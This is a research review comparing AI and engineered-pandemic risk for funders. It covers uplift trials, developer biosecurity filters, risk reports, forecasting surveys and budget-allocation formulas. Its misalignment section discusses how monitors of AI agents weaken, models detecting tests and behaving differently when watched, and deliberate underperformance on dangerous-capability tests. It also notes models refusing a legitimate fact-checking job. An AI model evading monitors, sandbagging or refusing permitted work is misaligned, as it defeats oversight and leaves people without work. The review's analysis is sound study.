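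Automation could make a user's lack of practical skill matter less. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and direct the equipment that performs it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories could widen access to useful research but also lower the barriers to dangerous work. He adds that people built AutoDNA, kept it supplied and repaired some of its faults, and that its developers did not test how much it would help a novice. If such laboratories became common, Active Site's result would be much less relevant, because it depends on participants doing the work themselves.

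There also seem to be no published trials of experts in a real laboratory. This gap is significant because experts can ask better questions and recognise more of a model's mistakes, so a model might become dangerous in their hands well before it makes much difference to a beginner.

### The safeguards that developers switched on

Developers have added safeguards without waiting for firm evidence that their models are dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution, because the model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.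 The company focused mainly on biological weapons because their consequences could be the worst.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies thus treated their models as dangerous until shown to be safe. Funders can therefore take strict safeguards as only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

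By 2026, Anthropic's stated reasons had become more definite. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had seen "concerning results" in uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such attempts suggest that some people with harmful intentions would turn to a chatbot, but they do not show that those people could have succeeded.

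The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, automatic filters that block a conversation if it appears to concern a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Webull, an investment platform, carried a report that Anthropic had fixed the fault and found no sign of misuse, but had acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The episode probably did little harm, but it shows that a safeguard's written description can be a poor guide to how well the safeguard works in practice.

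Filters also block legitimate work. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity research, but nearly every model he tried refused, so he finished the job by hand. Stricter filters would cause more such refusals, and some researchers might switch to models with fewer restrictions. Users can download such models and run them without a filter, and may be able to train them not to refuse.

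In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risks from known and novel types of chemical and biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. It did not claim that its models could replace the scarce experts that a novel weapon would require. Since no AI company can control every model, CSIS recommends several layers of defence at different stages of biological work. Governments have started to fund some of this. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with funding of up to £300 million (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)).

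### Tests for misaligned behaviour

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model that cooperates. The incidents of July 2026 showed that models can also be misaligned, but it is much harder to judge how likely misalignment is to lead to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts such a judgement. It divides the case for safety into separate claims, including these:

- Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use without anyone noticing.
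- The misalignment that the company already knows about would cause little harm on average.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has discovered, is very unlikely.
- If a model did act harmfully, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In February, it had called the same risk very low.

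In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. Their main reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

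Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models for this purpose. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but according to METR, it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change during its checks. Outside scrutiny on these terms is better than none, but Anthropic chose most of the evidence.

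If developers cannot guarantee that a model is aligned, they need to catch it when it misbehaves. Many now use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and this monitor can block an action before it causes harm. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked how well this could work on new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

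One change is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Its finding is about how likely monitors are to catch misconduct, and does not show that misconduct has become more common. A model that is hard to monitor may still behave well, but a clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour when monitoring is weaker.

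Models have also become more likely to suspect that someone is testing them. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an article that accompanied the research, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of its tests. Anthropic had listed the same problem among the limitations of its risk report and acknowledged that such awareness might be more widespread than it believed.

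### Interpreting the results

A null result from a small trial should change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to double a novice's chance of success or to have no effect. A trial like Active Site's would detect a real doubling about one time in three, and would show a false effect about one time in 20 if AI made no difference. After a null result, the reader's probability of a doubling should fall from 50% to about 41%. Active Site's trial is more useful for ruling out very large effects. If mid-2025 models had made novices ten times as likely to finish, about two-thirds of the AI group would have finished, but only four people did.

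With the same assumptions, a positive result would raise the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 87%, but this would be a conclusion about a task, not about attacks. Uplift multiplies an unknown starting risk. Even large uplift on one part of the work need not raise the total risk by the same factor, because an attacker may fail at another part and some outbreaks begin with accidents. Forecasters seem to have allowed for this, since they associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

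A test can be unrepresentative if the model suspects it is being tested. For example, a model might misbehave in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% of cases when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, testers will see misconduct in about 0.3% of them. In ordinary use, where it might never be suspicious, the rate would be 5%, about 17 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in ordinary use.

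These numbers are invented, and a model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. It might behave worse because it believes that nobody can get hurt. In the UK institute's replay of the July incident, telling the model that its target was a real person did not change how often it attacked. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of this suspicion on each model, for instance by comparing tests with records of real use.

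A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on biological tests of dangerous abilities, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. Nothing suggests that this explains Active Site's result, but confidence in future biological tests will depend partly on progress in alignment.

Funders can't put the results of uplift trials and misalignment tests on a common scale. Uplift trials estimate how much AI multiplies an unknown biological risk, while misalignment tests count small acts of misconduct whose relation to a catastrophe is also unknown. More funding would improve the biological evidence more predictably than the evidence on misalignment. A trial with 500 people and current models would narrow the estimate of uplift for novices, and a similar trial with experts would begin to fill the largest gap. For misalignment, researchers first need tests that a model can't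 distinguish from real work, or methods whose results don't depend on whether the model detects a test.

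## What forecasters and experts estimate

Comparing the size of two risks requires probabilities, which have to be estimated from arguments, the historical record and test results. Philosophers, AI researchers, biologists and experienced forecasters have all made such estimates, and they disagree widely. Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction range from 1 in 200,000 to more than 1 in 2.

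### Ord's estimates and the Oxford survey

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put it at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so AI accounts for more than half of it.

He thought there was about an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century and, if it did, about a one in five chance that people would lose control of their future. Together, these put the risk from AI at about one in ten. He gave no such calculation for engineered pandemics.

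Ord thought that each figure had about the right order of magnitude but could easily be three times too high or too low. He also assumed that humanity would take the dangers more seriously than it does now; otherwise, he would have put the total at about 1 in 3. He gave numbers because words such as "grave" leave readers guessing how large a risk the writer means.

Before Ord's book, many writers took their figures from an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran at a conference in Oxford in 2008. The median participant gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median for biological risks as 2.05% (XPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament). Hadshar also lists a 5% chance of superintelligent AI killing a billion people, so the participants apparently thought that an AI able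 to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

In a 2020 review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor objected that Ord described dangerous abilities at length but said little about how they would lead to the end of humanity. Thorstad later made a similar complaint about the chapter on pandemics. Hadshar gives Fodor's own estimate of the risk from AI as 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

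One reply to Fodor is that uncertainty usually raises a very small estimate. Even a 1% chance that Ord's 10% estimate for AI is right would put the risk at 0.1% or more, 200 times Fodor's figure. But this reply supports only a hundredth of Ord's estimate. Accepting the full 10% requires finding his argument convincing, and Ord presented his numbers as judgements rather than results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

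The 2022 tournament was an attempt to improve on one person's judgement. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. They spent only a few months on 59 questions, whereas *The Precipice* took years to write, but they had to defend their answers to one another.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and forecast again. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams debated and revised their forecasts. In the fourth stage, participants could look at another team's reasoning before making a final forecast.

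The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best earned more. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast well.

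Reciprocal scoring rewards careful reasoning if careful people tend to reach the same answers, but it also rewards familiarity with the group whose answers are being predicted. The participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but among the five with the best scores it was 0.24%. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may not reflect greater accuracy.

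The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The pathogen forecasts come from the separate survey, which the organisers ran before and after the tournament; the table uses the later answers. The "experts" on each risk are specialists in that subject. The nuclear experts' figures come from *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post that reproduced the tournament's results.

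| Risk | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Williams reports that both groups consider a biological catastrophe less likely than one caused by AI or nuclear weapons, even when the risks from the two kinds of pathogen are added together. The superforecasters' estimates for biology and AI are close, at 1.8% and 2.13%. Superforecasters rank the extinction risks in the same order, but the specialists do not, because the biological experts' estimate of 1% is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

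That 1% estimate is weak. Fourteen biological experts answered the survey before the tournament and seven answered the one after it, so the median is the fourth-highest answer. Eight of the original fourteen were graduate students. The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and they told a reader that these experts were probably more worried about catastrophe than attendees of an ordinary health security conference would be.

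The biological forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Williams found that experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about particular routes to disaster than about extinction. The median expert expected 3.4 attacks with biological weapons that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 2. For attacks that kill more than 100,000, the median expert expected none, while superforecasters expected about 0.2. Yet the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times the superforecasters'. The forecasts are for different dates, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and a median of zero can hide a few experts who expect a catastrophe. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of the separate routes. She also raises the possibility that the experts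 were thinking of a route nobody had asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

Several teams noted that the past rate of natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity implied about a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. The median estimates were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for experts, mainly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance to stop most outbreaks earlier. For engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, the medians were 4% for superforecasters and 10.25% for experts.

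### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions, counting each date and part separately. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progressed faster than either group had expected, based on four questions. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

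| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the questions. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. Neither group's members individually beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen.

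The errors about AI do affect the long-run forecasts in one way, because the estimated risk of extinction depends on whether artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that it had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now thinks such AI is nearly certain by 2070 should therefore raise the estimate to about 1%, going by the group's own median.

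But 1% is still only a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption. Faster progress can explain part of the disagreement. The rest is about what would happen once very capable AI existed, which maths scores do little to settle. Sceptics in the tournament thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. Worried participants replied that an AI system might have many possible methods and would need to succeed only once.

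### The debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Four months of discussion changed few minds, and some participants thought the format was partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten the question.

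*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a later, smaller project by the institute, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and ought to change somebody's mind. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

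The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe harm meant extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics evidently took the danger seriously but expected it to arrive more slowly, or to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

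The small value of those 2030 questions is discouraging for funders, because it means that several more years of evidence will probably not change either side's views much. Funders therefore have to divide their money before the disagreement is settled.

### Forecasts of epidemics that AI helps to cause

Questions about biological risk can be narrower. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions. These are the experts' median estimates.

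| Situation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections against users tricking a model into helping them and a legal requirement that DNA suppliers check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. Few forecasts in either field put a number on the benefit of a specific policy, so this one is more useful to a grantmaker than another estimate of total risk, although it is still an opinion rather than a measurement.

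Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts would therefore put the yearly risk at 1.5% instead of 0.3%, and the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years at about 14% instead of 3%. This reading may overstate the increase. Participants who thought the test result was years away may have imagined a world that was also more advanced in other ways, and Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that good answers on paper don't translate directly into practical skill.

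The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 people how likely a large human-caused outbreak was, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The respondents then learned that AI had given novices no clear benefit in Active Site's trial. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them.

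These estimates cannot be compared with the tournament's figures for catastrophe, because their threshold of 100,000 deaths is 8,000 times lower. An epidemic of that size would be terrible, but many ordinary influenza seasons kill more people worldwide.

### What AI researchers say

In 2023, the research project AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, which received answers from 2,778 people. One version of its question was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large figures.

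Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AI's main scientific association, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the organisers used four versions of the question about that risk and that everyone who finished the survey answered two. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words.

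That reply addresses the wording of single questions but not Dietterich's refusal. The organisers had invited about 20,000 people, and roughly 14% took part. About half of those who answered gave 5% or more. The share of all those invited who hold that view could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, depending on how the non-respondents would have answered. The true share is surely nowhere near either limit, but the survey alone can't establish how far the non-respondents would move the median.

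Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In a small poll at Harvard, audience members at a public event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Their question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded, which may explain a little of the difference, as may advances in AI since 2023. The main reason, though, is that people who are worried about AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers.

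Funders can consult a survey about AI with a large but skewed sample, but the usual sources for these comparisons include no similar survey of thousands of biologists about engineered pandemics. The tournament's most alarming figure for biological risk came from seven people.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers from May and June 2026. The institute used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe and described scenarios with different speeds of AI progress. These included a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

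| AI-related catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12%, without assuming anything about how fast AI would progress. Four years later, after surprisingly fast progress, a different group of experts gave a lower figure, even for a world of rapid progress. The choice of experts seems able to affect these estimates more than intervening developments in AI can.

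Superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The long dispute between superforecasters and experts is mainly about how likely AI is to go beyond a serious accident and cause a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people, or everyone.

Estimates from open forecasting platforms fall in between. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that as of March 2026, users of the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists much higher public estimates from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of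 extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These researchers know the technology well, but their estimates drew attention because they were high, so an average of them would mean very little.

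### Wording and published numbers

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities, and their estimates can depend heavily on the format of the answer. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, respondents who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Someone who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the lowest point on a percentage scale.

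An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought that this had affected the tournament less, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody repeated the test on either group, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enough to turn 3% into something like the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The estimates also influence one another. Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and anyone involved in that community by 2022 had probably seen Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 30. If they started from his figures and adjusted them, their answers partly repeat his. The same applies to superforecasters who look up earlier superforecasters'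 medians.

### Pandemics that count twice

An AI-assisted pandemic can count as an engineered pandemic, an AI catastrophe or both. Ord's categories separate the two fairly well, because his AI estimate covers unaligned systems, and a pandemic caused by someone misusing an obedient system would count as an engineered pandemic. The tournament's categories overlap more, because its teams listed biological weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Its biological experts may also have had AI in mind when they answered about pathogens.

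A made-up example shows why this matters. Imagine 100 possible futures. AI plays a part in a catastrophe in ten of them and an engineered pandemic occurs in four, but three of these are the same futures, in which AI helped to cause the pandemic. The chance of either is then 11%, not 14%. The comparison between the two risks changes even more:

- If the three shared futures count under both headings, AI looks 2.5 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics.
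- If they count only as AI, it looks ten times as dangerous.
- If they count only as pandemics, it looks less than twice as dangerous.

The tournament's totals can't show how much the estimates for different causes of catastrophe overlap. The experts' medians for each cause add up to about 24%, more than the 20% they gave for all causes together, as double counting would produce. But the superforecasters' medians add up to about 8%, less than the 9% they gave for all causes. Medians from different groups of people need not add up to the total in any case.

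As AI spreads, its risks are becoming harder to separate from other risks in forecasts. In 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. On that view, forecasts of AI risk increasingly include every other kind of catastrophic risk, which makes them less useful for deciding whether to fund an AI laboratory's critics or a maker of protective masks. Forecasters could address this by giving separate figures for pandemics with and without AI assistance, and for AI catastrophes that involve no pathogen.

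### How much a ratio can bear

A funder who distrusts the absolute numbers might still hope to rely on their ratio. At first sight the sources agree quite well.

| Source and outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, extinction | 5% | 2.05% (all pathogens) | 2.4 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Tournament experts, catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 4 |
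| Tournament experts, extinction | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |

Five of the six ratios are between 2 and 4. The sixth is higher and depends on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens. Their estimate before the tournament was about ten times higher, which would lower the ratio to about 4 if their AI estimate had stayed the same.

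The agreement is some evidence that AI is the larger risk, but weaker evidence than the table suggests. The first four rows come from overlapping groups of people who had read one another's work. A ratio is also usually less certain than either of its parts. Ord allowed each of his figures an error of a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the ratio could be off by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, so his ratio of 3 could be anything from 0.6 to 14. A ratio below 1 would mean that engineered pandemics are the larger risk.

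The errors in the two estimates are probably not independent, which makes their ratio more reliable. The tournament's participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks. If a forecaster is too pessimistic about everything, both estimates will be too high by a similar factor and the ratio will be about right. But the most important uncertainties, such as whether capable AI systems will seek power or whether anyone can make a pathogen much worse than natural ones, each affect only one risk, so errors about them do not cancel in the ratio.

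A ratio of about 3 is therefore enough to reject a claim that either risk is negligible compared with the other, at least for catastrophes short of extinction. It isn't enough to justify giving AI three times as much money as biotechnology, or even to show that AI should receive more.

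## How funders choose between the two: criteria and cost-effectiveness models

To divide money between two risks, a funder has to judge how large each risk is, how much of it another dollar would remove, and how much that reduction is worth. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published its reasoning on these questions from 2014 onwards, which makes its choice of causes the best documented.

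### Why biosecurity came first in 2015

In a 2014 post, Berger put biosecurity first, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet to offset global warming) second and AI third. He thought each might have a 1% or higher chance of causing extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years. Biosecurity stood out to him because it combined a credible present threat, natural pandemics, with a more speculative one from new biotechnology. He was much less sure about AI. Most academic AI researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them, although he had not seen a rigorous public assessment that supported their view. Karnofsky disagreed in a note on the post, arguing that the stakes justified work on AI even if it was unlikely to make a difference.

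Open Philanthropy published a fuller ranking in 2015 and rated each risk informally, in words. Five of the ratings were:

| Risk | Priority | Level of risk | Opportunities for a philanthropist | Need for a full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Low |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
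| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Few suitable ones left | High |

Biosecurity and AI have the same rating for risk. Open Philanthropy considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on its list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", so its reasons for preferring biosecurity were mostly about what a donor could do. Governments spent heavily on biosecurity but left many gaps, and a foundation might influence how they used their money. The field was also so complicated that Open Philanthropy's immediate goal was to hire a specialist to run the work.

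The uncertainty about AI came from events earlier that year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, held a conference that was followed by an open letter. The letter persuaded Open Philanthropy that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and useful research to do. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. These events made AI seem more important but less neglected, and Open Philanthropy could not tell how crowded the field now was.

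These ratings were judgements about the next grant or hire, which explains why geomagnetic storms ranked above nuclear weapons despite a lower risk rating. Nobody calculated them, and a reader can't tell from words such as "high" how much more promising biosecurity looked than AI.

### Why AI became a priority in 2016

A year later, Karnofsky planned to give AI more of his senior colleagues' time than any other cause, though not necessarily more money. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he justified this with the same three criteria.

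On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, but thought misuse or a major accident could be globally catastrophic. He did not think such an accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He knew of no other possible development that was as likely to change the world so much in that time and had such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes.

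In assessing neglectedness, Karnofsky found that few researchers worked mainly on reducing risks from AI. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Karnofsky acknowledged that well-funded AI laboratories might eventually do all the necessary work themselves.

Tractability had long been his main doubt. He had believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that research done in 2016 would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because 20 years no longer seemed too short, and partly because researchers had described technical problems they could already study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal. He also thought that philanthropy was well suited to supporting a young field for years, so a grant could be useful by training people even if its project failed.

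Open Philanthropy had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers and had spoken with 25 by then. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but some prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". In September, Karnofsky (2016) listed AI first among three subjects on which he had changed his mind.

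His argument supports treating AI as a major cause, but it doesn't show that AI deserved more funding than biosecurity. He compared the stakes only in general terms and did not estimate what a given sum would achieve in either field.

### Equal marginal returns

Economists' standard rule for dividing a budget between two causes is to move money to the one where the next dollar would do more good, until the next dollar would do equal good in both. The rule works because each additional dollar usually does less good than the last, since donors fund the best projects first.

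Suppose that the good done in a cause is w × ln(S). S is the total that everyone spends on it, and w is a weight. With this formula, each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. The weight therefore depends on the size of the risk and on the share of it that each doubling would remove, which correspond to importance and tractability. For two causes, the total good is

w₁ ln(S₁) + w₂ ln(S₂).

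The good done by the next dollar is the slope of each term, w₁/S₁ for the first cause and w₂/S₂ for the second. Dividing by S is how neglectedness enters the calculation, since a dollar does less in a field that already has a lot of money. The best division makes the two slopes equal:

w₁/S₁ = w₂/S₂, and therefore S₁/S₂ = w₁/w₂.

The ideal totals are therefore in the same ratio as the weights. If the weights are 3 and 1 and no one else funds either cause, a funder with $400 million should give $300 million to the first and $100 million to the second.

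Now suppose that others already spend $100 million usefully on the second cause. The ideal split of the $500 million total is $375 million and $125 million, so the funder should give $375 million to the first cause and only $25 million to the second. If others were spending $200 million on the second cause, it would already have more than its ideal share of $150 million, and the funder should give everything to the first.

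Governments spend billions of dollars a year on biosecurity, but much of that money pays for work that would do little against an extreme pandemic. If all of it counted as useful, the formula would leave nothing for a foundation to add. Similarly, some of AI companies' safety spending mainly makes their products more reliable. A funder has to decide how much of other people's spending replaces its own, and that decision can change the formula's result more than a new forecast would.

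The weights are also uncertain. Ord estimates that AI is about three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics. If the errors in his two figures are independent, a plausible range for that ratio is about 0.6 to 14. If both figures were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 27. A ratio between 0.6 and 14 would put AI's ideal share of the $400 million between $150 million and $373 million, assuming the two causes were equally tractable and nobody else were funding them. If each doubling of biosecurity spending removed three times as large a share of its risk as a doubling of AI spending did, a ratio of 3 would lead to an even split.

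A moderate mistake about the weights wastes a fairly small share of the budget. If the true weights are 3 and 1 but the funder gives each cause $200 million, the result is as good as that of an ideally divided budget of $351 million, so about an eighth of the money is wasted. Funders therefore have good reason not to delay grants in the hope of finding the exact ratio.

### How quickly returns diminish

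Cotton-Barratt argued for the logarithmic assumption in *Areas of endeavour* by imagining a field with many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, and no link between a problem's difficulty and the good its solution would do. If there are about as many problems at each level of difficulty, each doubling of effort solves about the same number.

This argument works less well near the beginning or end of a field, or if one discovery matters far more than all the others. AI safety could be such a case if making very capable systems safe depends on a single breakthrough. The argument also doesn't fit some biosecurity spending. For example, doubling a stockpile of masks protects roughly twice as many people, until there are enough for everyone who needs one.

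In a more general formula, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to w/S^η. The logarithmic case has an η of 1, and a lower η means returns diminish more slowly. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that this formula follows if the available projects have a power-law distribution of cost-effectiveness. It also reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants.

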